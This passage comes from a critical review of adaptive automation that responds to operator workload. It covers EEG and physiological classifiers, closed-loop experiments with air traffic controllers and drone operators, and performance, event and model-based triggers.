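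The signals may contain more information about workload than these results suggest. Researchers usually label segments by task load, so if an experienced controller finds the fast level easy, a classifier that correctly detects his low workload is marked wrong. Pušica and colleagues found that classifiers did better in multitasking studies that labelled segments by workload ratings instead. One reached 86% with two levels in a driving simulator, where a professional provided the ratings. Another reached 94% with three levels, but the participants in that dataset mostly gave low ratings to rest and high ratings to work, and rest is easy to recognise.

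### Learning the task instead of the strain

A classifier uses any difference that helps it tell easy segments from hard ones. Suppose researchers make the soldier's work harder by adding radio messages to the labelling. Listening itself affects brain activity, so the classifier can succeed by detecting whether he is listening. It might then raise an alarm during a routine weather report but not when he has too many images to label.

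Pušica and colleagues describe an experiment in which only the hardest of three levels included radio messages. The classifier was right 75% of the time on new people, but because of the radio messages, it is unclear how much of that accuracy came from recognising workload. They recommend keeping the same tasks at every level and changing only how often they occur. But people who handle more events also press more keys, move their eyes more and hear more sounds, and a classifier can learn from all of these. Any remaining difference in EEG therefore doesn't have to reflect workload, although Pušica and colleagues believe it must.

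A classifier can also learn to recognise the person. One public EEG dataset contains recordings of 48 people at rest and at work, with a single workload rating for each period. A neural network scored 99% when it was trained and tested on segments from the same people, but only 67% on new people. EEG is distinctive enough to identify individuals, so the network could recognise whose segment it was and reproduce that person's rating without measuring workload.

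Testing a classifier on a new task is a good way to find out what it has learned. In one experiment with three similar memory tasks, classifiers were 86–89% accurate on the task they were trained on but performed below chance on the others. In another, a classifier trained on a memory task gave estimates during a flight simulation that were unrelated to the flight's difficulty. Transfer worked better between very similar tasks. One classifier reached 89% accuracy across a memory task and an addition task, but the addition also relied heavily on memory, and people found the two tasks about equally demanding.

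*A Feasibility Study of Using an In-Ear EEG System* (2026) reports accuracy above 70% in distinguishing low from high workload with electrodes in the ear, which would be much easier to wear at work than a cap. This held for arithmetic, for finger tapping and for a classifier trained on both. Because that classifier had examples of both tasks to learn from, its accuracy does not show how well it would work on a third, although the paper takes the result as a sign that the method generalises across tasks.

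### Speech, movement and emotion

Even a classifier trained to detect workload can give a false reading when something else changes the signals. Byrne and Parasuraman (1996) warned in *Psychophysiology and Adaptive Automation* about movement, surroundings such as temperature, and differences between people, which make calibration necessary. Light is a particular problem for pupil measurements, because the soldier's pupils widen when he looks from a bright screen to a dark road.

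When a soldier speaks, the electrodes on his scalp pick up electrical activity from his face and jaw muscles, and changes in his breathing affect his heart. Researchers can't solve this by discarding data recorded during speech, because the soldier may be busiest when he is on the radio. *Lobe-wise cognitive load detection using empirical Fourier decomposition and optimized machine learning* notes that stress can also alter breathing, skin conductance and heart-rate variability. A soldier who is frightened but has little to do could therefore appear overloaded.

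Physical effort can greatly affect how accurately a machine reads workload. In one of the studies that Pušica and colleagues review, people did flight-like tasks while using either a treadmill or an exercise bike. When tested on people it had not been trained on, a classifier distinguished two levels of task difficulty with 71% accuracy on the treadmill but only 57% on the bike, which is not much better than guessing.

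Mehta and Parasuraman point out that software can remove much of the noise that blinks and movement add to EEG, even while the person is working. Filtering cannot remove the effect of emotion in the same way, because fear really does change a soldier's heart rhythm. Heard and colleagues instead estimate workload from posture, speech and background noise. But their system also has to identify the person's current task, which it infers from his last input. That inference could be wrong if, for example, a soldier last entered a vehicle label but is now looking at a map and working out what to tell headquarters.

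### When overload is rare

Many experiments include about as much hard work as easy work. If overload is rare on the job, even a fairly accurate system will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose the soldier is overloaded 10% of the time. The system raises an alarm in 85% of the checks when he is overloaded and in 15% of the checks when he is not. In 1,000 checks, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
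|---|---|---|---|
| Overloaded | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Not overloaded | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Only 85 of the 220 alarms are correct, or about 39%. The system's overall accuracy is 85%, which is lower than the 90% that a system that never raised an alarm would score. When the system doesn't raise an alarm, the soldier is coping in 98% of cases.

With the same system, 85% of alarms would be correct if the operator were overloaded half the time, but only about 10% would be if the operator were overloaded 2% of the time. For new people doing flight-like tasks, accuracy in distinguishing two levels of workload was 76%. At that accuracy, with equal rates of false alarms and missed overload, only 26% of alarms would be correct if people were overloaded 10% of the time. A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score to trigger an alarm, but the system will then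 miss more overload.

Averaging over a longer period can reduce both kinds of error because random fluctuations partly cancel out. Suppose the 85% and 15% apply to a ten-second average, errors in successive ten-second periods are independent, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The alarm threshold is halfway between the average scores for the two states.

| Averaging period | Overload detected | False alarms when coping | Alarms that are correct | Typical delay |
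|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 85% | 15% | 39% | 5 s |
| 20 s | 93% | 7% | 59% | 10 s |
| 40 s | 98% | 2% | 85% | 20 s |

The delay is about half the averaging period, because the average crosses the threshold once overload fills roughly half of that period. With a 40-second average, the system would usually miss a 15-second burst of work. The detection rates in the table apply only to overload that lasts at least the whole period.

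Real gains from averaging are likely to be smaller, because many errors are not independent. If the soldier is frightened for five minutes, his heart signals will be misleading for all five. Averaging for longer also makes the measurement too slow to be useful. In a study that Pušica and colleagues review, a classifier reached 92% with segments of three and a half minutes, but the hard level had 24 times as many events as the easy one, which made the two easier to tell apart. The soldier's rush of images could be over before the first segment was complete.

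Heard and colleagues' system acts only after three estimates of overload in a row, to keep the automation from switching on and off repeatedly. Each estimate uses 30 seconds of data and comes five seconds after the last, so neighbouring estimates share 25 seconds of data. A half-minute conversation that raises the soldier's heart rate could therefore distort all three.

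## What happened when brain and body signals controlled the automation

Automation that responds to brain and body signals could help on balance even if the sensors sometimes misread the operator. Researchers have tested this in closed-loop experiments, in which a person's signals control the automation while they work. In the best-controlled experiments, people did better at a simple tracking task if their own brain waves determined when the automation switched on and off than if it switched at other times. Experiments with more realistic work had weaker comparisons, so their results may come from having help at all rather than from getting it at the right moment.

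### Negative and positive feedback

In 1995, Pope, Bogart and Bartolome presented a system that could automate all, some or none of a person's tasks. They first had to find out which combination of brain waves was a good index of engagement. Prinzel and colleagues explain that Pope's team tested several combinations under two opposite rules.

Under negative feedback, the system counteracts changes in engagement, much as a thermostat counteracts changes in temperature. It gives people more to do when they become less engaged and less to do when they become more engaged. Under positive feedback, it reinforces the change instead. In a later version with a single tracking task, the rules were:

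| Engagement index | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Below the person's baseline | The person tracks by hand | The system tracks |
| Above the person's baseline | The system tracks | The person tracks by hand |

Suppose someone's baseline index is 5.5, and the index rises by 0.5 every ten seconds while they track by hand and falls at the same rate while the system tracks. They start at 5.2. Under negative feedback, they get the tracking task, reach 5.7, lose the task, fall back to 5.2 and get it again. The index stays close to the baseline, and the task switches between the person and the system every ten seconds. Under positive feedback, the system takes over the tracking at 5.2, the index falls to 4.7 and then 4.2, and the person never gets the task back unless something else rouses them.

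A good index should therefore produce short, regular cycles under negative feedback and longer, more variable ones under positive feedback. An index unrelated to the work would behave much the same under both. Pope and his colleagues found the clearest contrast with the ratio of beta to alpha plus theta, so later researchers used it. Their result shows that a system can steady this index by reassigning tasks, but not that doing so helps people work better.

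The 1995 system responded to whether the index was rising or falling, regardless of its level. If a drowsy person's index rose from 3.0 to 3.4, the system could take work away even though the person's engagement was still far below normal. Prinzel, Freeman, Scerbo and Mikulka corrected this in 1997 by comparing the index with each person's baseline.

### Why positive feedback is a weak comparison

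With this baseline version, people tracked better under negative than positive feedback. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues report in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (2016) that a similar 1999 experiment by Freeman and colleagues also found lower workload when the automation was active. Freeman, Mikulka and colleagues describe three more tracking experiments in *Evaluation of a Psychophysiologically Controlled Adaptive Automation System* (2000). They calculated the index in two ways and, in the first experiment, recorded from the frontal, parietal and temporal areas of the head.

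Comparing the two kinds of feedback is a reasonable way to choose an index, but it can't show that the system improves on ordinary work. Positive feedback pushes people towards boredom or strain, so they may perform worse under it than they would without any adaptive system. Suppose someone's average tracking error is 10 in ordinary work, 10 under negative feedback and 14 under positive feedback. Error is then 29% lower under negative feedback than under positive feedback, but no lower than in ordinary work.

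Negative feedback also makes the task switch between person and machine more often, which can affect tracking by itself. In 1995 Scallen, Hancock and Duley had six pilots do tracking, fuel management and system monitoring while the automation changed on a fixed timetable. The pilots tracked better with 15-second cycles than with longer cycles of up to a minute. Hadley and colleagues found the same with nine participants in 1998, though they rated the short cycles as more work. The automation in both experiments ignored the participants' mental state. If frequent switching improves tracking whatever its timing, people could do better under negative feedback even if the brain signals were no help.

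### The same switching at other times

Prinzel and colleagues designed their 2001 experiment to separate the two explanations. They randomly assigned 36 people to three groups. Everyone had to keep a drifting marker on target, in a task that alternated between manual and automatic control. Meanwhile, they listened to a series of tones with an occasional high one.

In the first group, each person's engagement index controlled the alternation. Each member of the second group was a yoked control who received the same sequence of changes as someone in the first. The third group received random sequences that resembled those of the first group. If only frequent switching mattered, the three groups should have done about equally well. The yoked participants should also have tracked better on schedules generated under negative feedback than on those generated under positive feedback.

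The first group had significantly lower tracking error than either of the others. They also rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire. Their brain responses to the tones, including the P300, were larger, so they seem to have had more attention to spare.

This is good evidence that the timing mattered. However, everyone in the experiment had automation that switched on and off, so the results don't show whether brain-timed switching is better than manual tracking throughout or a well-chosen fixed level of automation. They also provide little evidence about overload, because the system gave people the tracking task when their engagement was below average and took it away when it was above average, whether or not they were struggling. The benefit may have come from giving people something to do when their attention drifted, rather than from relieving them when they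 had too much to do.

The experiment can look like several independent ones because it appears in different publications. Prinzel's doctoral thesis, *A Psychophysiological Assessment of the Efficacy of Event-Related Potentials and Electroencephalogram* (1998), describes the same number of participants in the same three groups. *Effects of a psychophysiological system for adaptive automation on performance* (Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues, 2003) reports on a brain-driven system with the same main measures, probably from the same experiment.

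O'Hara and Higgins attribute an experiment with this design and these results to "Sebok et al. (2003)". Their bibliography lists work by Sebok from 2009 and 2010, but none from 2003. They most likely meant the 2003 article by Prinzel and his co-authors. All of these should therefore count as one study in favour of brain-driven automation.

### A 50% improvement over no help

In a 2007 experiment, Wilson and Russell tested automation for a task much closer to that of the soldier with the four drones. According to O'Hara and Higgins, participants controlled four simulated drones and used a set of rules to decide which targets to bomb. The system combined signals from the brain, heart and eyes. When these signals crossed a threshold, the system slowed the targets and put messages about the drones' condition in a tab that was quicker to reach than a separate display.

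Performance was 50% better with this help than without it. O'Hara and Higgins object that the comparison was only with unaided work, so the improvement may not depend on the adaptation. Slowing the targets gives people more time for each decision and would probably help at almost any moment. People might have done better still if the targets had been slow throughout. Crediting any of the 50% to the physiological trigger would require a yoked control group.

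The type of help also limits what a designer can conclude, because a simulator can slow down enemy vehicles but the soldier's software can't. The software would have to slow the drones, take over some of the work, or postpone less urgent tasks, and each of these could have drawbacks that slowing the enemy vehicles does not.

Wilson and Russell make a good general case for monitoring operators: engineers already monitor the rest of a system for signs of trouble but not the person running it. They also warn that physiological signals can change quickly, so a system that follows them too closely may interfere with the work. In *Real-time adaptive automation system based on identification of operator functional state*, Ting, Mahfouf and colleagues combined heart-rate variability with an index of task load. Their fuzzy model can treat someone as partly strained, so it could change the automation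 less abruptly than a system that switches at a single threshold.

### Helping student air traffic controllers

Aricò and colleagues tested brain-driven automation in a realistic air traffic control simulator. The 12 participants were students finishing three years of training at the French civil aviation school. They talked and moved as controllers normally do at work, which makes it harder to record a clean EEG than in a typical laboratory task.

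Before the test, researchers recorded each student's brain waves while the student handled three minutes of light traffic and three minutes of heavy traffic. A classifier learned to tell the two apart using theta waves at the front of the head and alpha waves further back. It was right 75% of the time on parts of the recordings not used for training. During the test, the system averaged the classifier's output over 30 seconds and turned the aids on whenever the average exceeded a threshold set for that student.

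The aids changed the display and did not take over any of the controlling:

- The system showed only critical alerts.
- It highlighted the aircraft that was speaking on the radio until the controller pointed to it.
- It marked a possible collision with a box that shrank around the aircraft's label, instead of a blinking colour.
- It removed aircraft that would not enter the controller's part of the sky.

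Each student did two 15-minute sessions, one with the brain-driven aids and one without. Traffic was light for the first five minutes and heavy for the last five. As intended, the aids came on more often in heavy traffic. The students reacted significantly faster in the session with aids (p = 0.045), but their workload ratings were not significantly lower (p = 0.068). Aricò and colleagues nevertheless treat the ratings as confirming that the aids reduced workload.

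The EEG workload index was also lower in heavy traffic when the system could turn the aids on. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the aids changed what the students saw. Alpha waves at the back of the head respond to visual input, so removing aircraft from the screen might affect the index even if the work is no easier. The reaction times are more convincing because they measure what the students did.

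The experiment had no session with the aids always on, so it can't show that the students needed a brain-driven system. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent aids could reduce workload too much in light traffic. That would be a serious concern if the system took over controlling traffic, but it is less obvious that highlighting the aircraft that is on the radio would leave a controller with too little to do.

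A simpler trigger might also have worked. The researchers made the second part of each session harder by changing the traffic, which the simulator could measure directly, so a rule that turned on the aids above a certain number of aircraft could have identified most of the heavy traffic without electrodes. Brain signals would justify the extra equipment if they also showed when a particular controller was struggling with ordinary traffic or coping easily with heavy traffic, but the experiment did not test this.

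In 2014, Abbass and colleagues combined EEG with measures of the traffic in a system that determined when to help controllers. Four expert controllers each worked in a simulator for 50 minutes. Aricò and colleagues report that the controllers thought they did better with the adaptive system, but that the difference in their ratings was not statistically significant.

### Giving work back to professional controllers

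Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used brain signals for the opposite purpose. They were concerned that controllers who only supervise automation would stop paying attention, so their system lowered the level of automation when the EEG indicated low vigilance, giving the controller more to do.

Fourteen professional controllers from Italy's air navigation service each worked through two 45-minute simulations based on traffic at Munich airport. In one, automation stayed at the highest level and resolved conflicts between aircraft by itself while the controller watched. In the other, the system checked the controller's vigilance every five minutes. If vigilance had been mostly low, the controller had to accept incoming aircraft and resolve conflicts by hand. The system also highlighted aircraft the controller had not looked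 at for some time and displayed questions about the traffic. When vigilance recovered, the system took over the manual tasks again.

| Measure | Fixed high automation | Adaptive automation | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance score from EEG (about 0 for low, 1 for high) | 0.42 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Time the system classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% | Yes |
| Eye fixations per second | 4.6 | 4.3 | Yes |
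| Overall NASA-TLX workload rating | 38 | 43 | No |

The vigilance score fell by about 50% between the first and last five minutes under fixed automation, but by 21% under adaptive automation. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner in the adaptive session. They reported slightly less mind-wandering and frustration, though neither difference was significant.

The score may partly reflect what the controllers were doing rather than how vigilant they were. To train the classifier, Di Flumeri and colleagues had each controller supervise traffic for 15 minutes and labelled the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. During those first five minutes, they also asked the controller two questions about the traffic, so the classifier could have learned to recognise someone answering a question. In the adaptive session, the system presented such questions whenever it had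 lowered the level of automation, and answering them could have raised the score directly.

The eye movements don't show clearly whether adaptive automation made controllers more vigilant. At the lower level of automation, controllers had to accept new aircraft by hand, so they had a reason to look at them sooner. Di Flumeri and colleagues had chosen the number of fixations per second as a sign of activity and therefore of vigilance. The rate was lower with adaptive automation, and they suggested that longer looks meant more careful attention. That may be right, but they would probably have taken a higher rate as evidence of vigilance too.

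Di Flumeri and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that they could not measure performance, because controllers had nothing to do when the automation was in full control. Yet they cite performance measures in the abstract as support for the results, and they write in the conclusion that controllers performed best with adaptive automation. One solution would be to make the automation fail occasionally and record how soon controllers notice, since noticing failures is the main reason to want a vigilant controller. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy did this with engine gauges in 1996.

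The researchers point out that a fairer test would include a session in which the automation changed at random times. They expect this to help too, though less than changes timed by the EEG. Their experiment suggests that occasional manual work keeps controllers more involved than 45 minutes of supervision. But it gives no reason to prefer EEG timing to a fixed schedule, which had already improved people's detection of failures in the 1996 experiment.

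### Predicting which workers will miss hazards

*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (Zhou and Liao, 2022) proposes using brain signals to adjust how readily a computer warns an operator about hazards on a construction site. A system that warns about everything suspicious produces many false alarms, and people may start to ignore it. The proposed system would give more warnings to operators whose EEG suggested they were likely to miss hazards, and fewer to the others.

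Researchers recorded EEG from 70 construction workers who looked at 120 photographs and judged whether each scene was safe. They sorted the workers into three groups by accuracy and trained a neural network to identify each worker's group from the EEG. It was right between 66% and 70% of the time, depending on the type of hazard. The researchers did not build the full system, and nobody received a warning, so the study can't show whether adjusting warnings based on EEG prevents accidents or makes people trust the system more.

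Zhou and Liao compare this accuracy with the 33% expected from guessing among three groups, but if one group was much larger than the others, always choosing it would score higher. Each worker also belonged to the same group throughout, and Zhou and Liao do not mention using different workers for the training and test data. The network might therefore have learned to recognise individual workers instead of signs that someone was about to miss a hazard.

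Even if the network did recognise less accurate workers, a company could identify them more easily with a short photograph test. EEG would have an advantage over such a test if it showed that a usually accurate worker was about to miss something because he was tired or distracted. To test this, researchers would have to predict changes in the same person's accuracy over time and adjust the warnings accordingly.

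### Wearing the sensors at work

The professional controllers in the experiment by Di Flumeri and colleagues used the adaptive system for one 45-minute test session, after a training session in which the experimenters changed the level of automation themselves. They wore 15 electrodes on a wired system and needed a new calibration before the test. The experiment did not test use on every shift for several weeks, when the electrodes might become uncomfortable, the calibration might drift, and controllers might learn what makes the automation change.

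People might also object to an employer monitoring their brain activity. The two main experiments with controllers didn't measure this. Their questionnaires covered workload and, in the Italian study, stray thoughts. Aricò and colleagues recruited volunteers and released only aggregate results, but an employee might not have a free choice about taking part or any control over who sees the data.

Such records could also be misleading. With fixed high automation, the Italian system classed the controllers as having low vigilance for 60% of the session on average, or 27 minutes out of 45. Di Flumeri and colleagues blame the automation for this, but a manager who saw only the scores could blame the controllers. An employer could reduce this risk by using the signals only to adjust the automation and then deleting them immediately. But deleting them would make it harder to investigate, after an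 accident, why the automation had changed.

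## Triggers based on performance, events and models of the operator

A system can look for signs that an operator needs help by scoring the operator's work, counting the events that need attention, or using a model to predict what the operator will have to do next. These methods require no electrodes, other body sensors or daily calibration. However, scores often fall only once the operator is already in trouble, and event counts ignore differences between people. A model can give earlier warning, but only if the operator is following a plan that the designer foresaw.

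### Scoring the operator's work

A performance trigger compares the operator's recent performance with a threshold. When there are several tasks, the system must first combine their scores, and the result depends on how it weights each task. Suppose the soldier with the four drones scores 90 out of 100 for answering the radio, 80 for keeping the drones on their routes and 50 for labelling vehicles. Automatic labelling turns on if his overall score falls below 70.

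| | Radio (90) | Routes (80) | Labelling (50) | Overall score | Does help come on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 73 | No |
| Weights by importance | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 64 | Yes |

With equal weights, good work on the two easier tasks hides the trouble with labelling. *Evaluation of an Adaptive Automation Trigger Based on Task Performance* (Crystal Miller, 2013) tested whether such weights matter in practice. People in earlier experiments with the same simulator had admitted to ignoring a demanding image task and concentrating on simple, frequent tasks that often took one click. This tended to keep the level of automation low while the images went undone.

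Thirty-two people supervised simulated drones in three 15-minute trials. They counted green diamonds in images, assigned targets to drones, replanned routes, and clicked on red aircraft and warning lights as they appeared. Only the image task's level of automation changed. At the lowest level, the software listed eight possible counts, and at the middle level it also recommended one of them. At the highest level, it showed only its recommendation, which took effect after 20 seconds unless the participant rejected it.

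The trigger worked in three steps:

1. It compared the time a participant took over a task with a three-second window based on earlier tests. For a red aircraft, the window was 6 to 9 seconds. A slower response scored +1, a faster one −1, and one within the window 0.
2. It multiplied this score by the task's importance. In the weighted version, the multiplier was 5 for red aircraft, 6 for assigning targets and replanning routes, and 1 for images and warning lights. In the unweighted version, it was always 1.
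3. It added the result to a running tally. The weighted tally started at 4, raised the level of automation at 8 and lowered it at 0. The unweighted tally started at 2, raised the level at 5 and lowered it at 0. After each change, the tally returned to its starting value.

If a participant was slow to click on the first red aircraft, the weighted tally went from 4 to 9 and the level rose at once. The unweighted tally went only from 2 to 3, and one quick click on a warning light cancelled the change.

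The weighted trigger changed the automation level seven to nine times per trial on average, and the unweighted one about four times. Participants counted the diamonds with similar accuracy under both (69% and 68%), and overall performance did not differ significantly. But people with the weighted trigger were significantly less surprised by what the automation did, even though the level changed more often. They also tended to think the changes matched their performance better.

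The experiment doesn't show that ranking the tasks by importance caused these differences, because the weighted trigger was also more sensitive. An unusually fast or slow response would move its tally by about 2.6 points on average, given how often each task occurred, and its limits were 4 points away. In the unweighted version, such a response moved the tally by 1 point, and the limits were 2 and 3 points away. A fairer comparison would have adjusted the limits so that both triggers changed the level about equally often. *Triggering changes in adaptive automation evaluation of task performance, priority and frequency* (Miller, Miller and Calhoun, 2014) describes the same comparison, apparently from the same experiment, so it does not add independent evidence.

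### Late and misleading scores

Performance measures detect problems late, as Scerbo and his co-authors warned, and an operator's extra effort can delay detection further. The soldier may keep his labelling score at 85 during a rush by concentrating harder and skipping his checks of the map.

The system also needs enough responses to tell a real decline from chance. De Greef and Arciszewski found that reaction times alone were an inadequate trigger in their naval system, because there were few important events per minute and reaction times varied widely. Suppose the soldier normally takes 10 seconds to answer an alert and 14 seconds when overloaded, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds in both cases. The system turns on help if his average exceeds 12 seconds. If it averages only four responses, it will be wrong about 25% of the time in either state. Reducing this to 5% takes about 25 responses,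 or more than 12 minutes at two alerts per minute.

A threshold can also be wrong for the individual. Someone who usually scores 95 may be struggling at 75, while someone who usually scores 68 may be working normally at 68. Montgomery's *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations* compared an absolute threshold with a rule that also required performance to keep changing beyond the threshold. The second rule led to better performance without heavy use of automation, although people did slightly worse on a secondary task. This is some evidence for considering the direction of change as well as the score, but waiting for a further decline can delay help even further.

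A soldier may score low because he has too much to do, but he may also be inexperienced, bored or deliberately leaving a task for later. If he is bored, giving him more automation could make the problem worse.

### Measuring spare capacity with a second task

A secondary task may reveal overload before the main task suffers. As the main task takes up more of a person's capacity, less is left for the secondary task, so performance on it should fall first. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, used this idea to decide when to help students with a simplified air traffic control task.

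The students had to find aircraft on a mostly hidden radar screen and clear them to land. They also watched a gauge on a second screen and pressed a key when its pointer left the green zone. Before the test, the researchers calculated each student's average success rate on the gauge and its standard deviation. During the test, automation came on when the rate fell more than one standard deviation below the average, and manual control returned when the rate rose to one standard deviation above the average. A student who averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points would get help below 70% and lose it at 90%. The control mode could change only at the end of a full minute.

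Kaber and Riley found in 1999 that the gauge task was a sensitive indicator of workload in this radar task. Kaber and colleagues explain that the two tasks make overlapping demands on perception and thinking. A secondary task without this overlap could fail to reveal the overload. For example, a soldier who is struggling to compare images may still be able to answer a simple spoken question.

The 2002 experiment also tested which part of the work to automate. It had 40 students in five groups. One group worked manually throughout, and each of the others got one kind of help:

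| What the computer helped with | How it helped |
|---|---|
| Gathering information | It moved the visible part of the radar screen and could lock on to aircraft |
| Analysing information | It listed each aircraft's speed, distance and possible collisions |
| Making decisions | It listed the aircraft in order of priority |
| Carrying out actions | It issued the clearance automatically after the student had made contact |

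Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapted better to changing automation of information gathering and action than of analysis and decision-making. They also found support for adaptive automation over completely manual control. When the computer gathers information or carries out an action, the student has less to do. But when it helps with analysis or decision-making, the student still has to read and understand a table of data or a ranked list, and a student who has got used to that help has to work out the situation without it when it disappears.

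However, the simulator presented five aircraft at a time to the groups that had computer help with information gathering or action, and six to those that had help with analysis or decisions. The main score was the percentage of aircraft cleared, so a student who cleared the same number would score lower with six. The researchers chose these numbers to make workload roughly equal, based on four people's ratings in a pilot test. That was reasonable for comparing workload, but it makes the performance comparison less reliable. A 2005 journal article by Kaber, Wright, Prinzel and Clamann appears to report the same experiment.

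De Greef and Arciszewski consider it unfeasible outside the laboratory to have operators watch an extra gauge just so that a computer can measure their spare capacity, and they argue for measuring the real work instead. A designer might use an existing low-priority duty, such as acknowledging routine messages, but then the operator's priorities would affect the measurement. Kaber and colleagues told students to divide their attention equally between the two tasks, but a student who chose to concentrate on the radar could trigger help without being overloaded.

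### Events that call for help

An event trigger works without measuring the operator. The event may be the start of an attack run, as in the earlier example, or an outside threat, such as the anti-aircraft radar that Feigh and colleagues mention. Because the designer specifies the response in advance, the crew can learn exactly when to expect it.

De Greef and Arciszewski use such triggers as a safety net in their naval system. The system intervenes if the officer has not engaged a hostile missile before it reaches a critical distance, or has not identified a track that has come too close. These triggers are narrower than ones based on the threat alone, because they also depend on whether the officer has already acted.

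The critical distance depends on how long the response takes. If the ship's defence needs 20 seconds and a missile approaches at 300 metres per second, the system must act when the missile is at least 6 kilometres away. For an aircraft approaching at 100 metres per second, 2 kilometres would be enough. With a single distance for both, the system would act much too early for the aircraft or too late for the missile.

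An officer may miss an approaching track because he is distracted, even if he is not overloaded. He may also be delaying the decision because its consequences are serious. An unidentified aircraft could be an airliner that has strayed off course, and he may be waiting for a reply on the radio. The event trigger cannot distinguish this deliberate wait from an oversight, so how much the automation should do depends on the harm its action could cause. Alerting him to an aircraft he already knows about does little harm, but firing at it could be a disaster.

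### Counting the work

When a problem builds up gradually, the system can measure how much work is waiting for the operator. Hilburn and colleagues tested an aid for air traffic controllers that planned descents and suggested how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. According to Kaber and colleagues, mental workload rose least when the aid came on only in heavy traffic, rather than staying on or off throughout.

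A simple count treats all work as equally demanding. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore base their estimate on a model by Mark Neerincx with three components: the share of time a person is occupied, how difficult the information is to process, and how often they must switch tasks. Work should not occupy more than 70–80% of the available time. In the naval system, the total number of tracks indicates how much time the work takes. Unknown, suspect and hostile tracks count as more difficult than friendly or neutral ones.

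If the soldier gets ten images per minute and needs 3 seconds for each, he spends 30 seconds on them. Two radio messages of 8 seconds each bring the total to 46 seconds, or 77% of the minute. With two more images, he is busy 87% of the time, and the system should help. But a new recruit who needs 5 seconds per image would already have 66 seconds of work in each minute with only ten images. A trigger based on the experienced soldier's times would leave the recruit without help at that point.

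De Greef and Arciszewski tested their estimate in two experiments. In the first, 18 university students identified aircraft and ships in three scenarios with 9, 19 and 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 and 16 behaved in a hostile way. The students rated their workload every 100 seconds, and the ratings rose significantly from each scenario to the next. The two counts therefore distinguish light from heavy work on average. But because both counts rose together, the experiment could not show how much each contributed, or whether the estimate would detect the smaller changes that matter near a threshold.

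The second experiment used the naval officers and assistants described earlier. The researchers analysed only the missions without adaptive automation. The anti-smuggling missions had a higher share of ambiguous tracks than the conventional ones. They also had more tracks waiting for a first identification, and participants responded more slowly but did not rate their workload higher.

The researchers think the participants kept their workload comfortable by concentrating on a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of missing something farther away. One participant said he should have rated his workload at the maximum for much of the time, because he had not finished all the work. A system that relied on his rating would have missed the problem, but one that counted difficult tracks could have detected it.

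The experiment also revealed a weakness in using unfinished work to measure performance. Warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did, especially in the harder missions, probably because they had learned to concentrate on the difficult cases and leave the easy ones to an assistant. In the experiment they worked without one. With a performance trigger, this sensible habit could register as overload. The designer would have to set different thresholds for the two jobs, or ignore tracks that officers normally leave to someone else.

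### Inferring what the operator intends

Models can also predict what the operator is about to do. In 1985 Norman Geddes described how a program could infer intentions by comparing a person's actions with known scripts and plans. Two years later, Rouse, Geddes and Curry made such inferences part of a broader architecture for supporting operators. In their design, a model of the operator's intentions, available resources and performance helps the system detect errors, choose what information to display and decide when to take over work.

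Suppose the soldier is either about to report a vehicle sighting or about to change a drone's route. Reports account for 30% of such occasions. He zooms in on a road in 80% of reports and 40% of route changes, and he opens the list of friendly convoys in 60% of reports and 5% of route changes. If the two actions are otherwise independent, the program can update its estimate as follows:

| What he has done | Chance that he is reporting a sighting | Chance that he is changing a route |
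|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 70% |
| Zoomed in on the road | 46% | 54% |
| Also opened the convoy list | 91% | 9% |

After the second action, the program could fill in the vehicle's location on a report form. If it had done so after the first, it would have been wrong more often than right. Waiting makes the inference more accurate but leaves less of the task for the program to help with.

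Once the program has the plan, it can also check for mistakes. O'Hara and Higgins report that Inagaki and Sheridan distinguish between failing to take a necessary action and taking an inappropriate one. If the soldier starts sending his report without checking the convoy list, the program could remind him. But if he has just learned over the radio that there are no convoys in the area, the program would wrongly treat the skipped check as an error.

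### Predicting conflicts between tasks

A system that knows the operator's plans can predict overload. Many such predictions use Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, which holds that people have partly separate capacities for seeing and hearing, and for spatial and verbal information. Two tasks interfere more if they need the same capacity. Labelling images while following the drones on a map is difficult because both tasks are visual and spatial. Labelling while listening to a radio message should be easier.

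Suppose one drone will reach a village at 14:05 and send back images that need labelling. At 14:06 another will reach a narrow valley, where the soldier has to watch its position closely. Both tasks last three minutes, so they overlap from 14:06 to 14:08. A model can predict this conflict ten minutes in advance, and the system could then delay one drone or prepare to label the images automatically. A performance trigger would not yet detect a problem.

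De Greef and Arciszewski describe WinCrew, a design tool that uses this theory to calculate workload from moment to moment under different divisions of work. Designers can use such models to reject bad rules before anyone has to work with them. Rusnock (2013) used simulations that predict workload to compare rules for when automation should start and stop helping. Simulation allows many more comparisons than an experiment with people, but the results depend on how closely the simulated operators resemble real ones.

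### Cockpit associates

The Pilot's Associate, a programme that DARPA and the US Air Force started in the 1980s, applied these ideas to fighter aircraft. The US Army later developed the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopters. Feigh and colleagues report that its Cockpit Information Manager reconfigured the cockpit according to a model of active, planned and completed tasks. A pilot moving from one task to another may need a different display, even if workload has not changed.

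Such a system must determine what the pilot is doing without constantly querying the pilot, usually by monitoring the pilot's inputs. Feigh and colleagues give a civilian example of the same method, a roof design program called SEDAR. It infers the designer's current task from the objects the designer selects in its menus, then adapts its criticism to that task.

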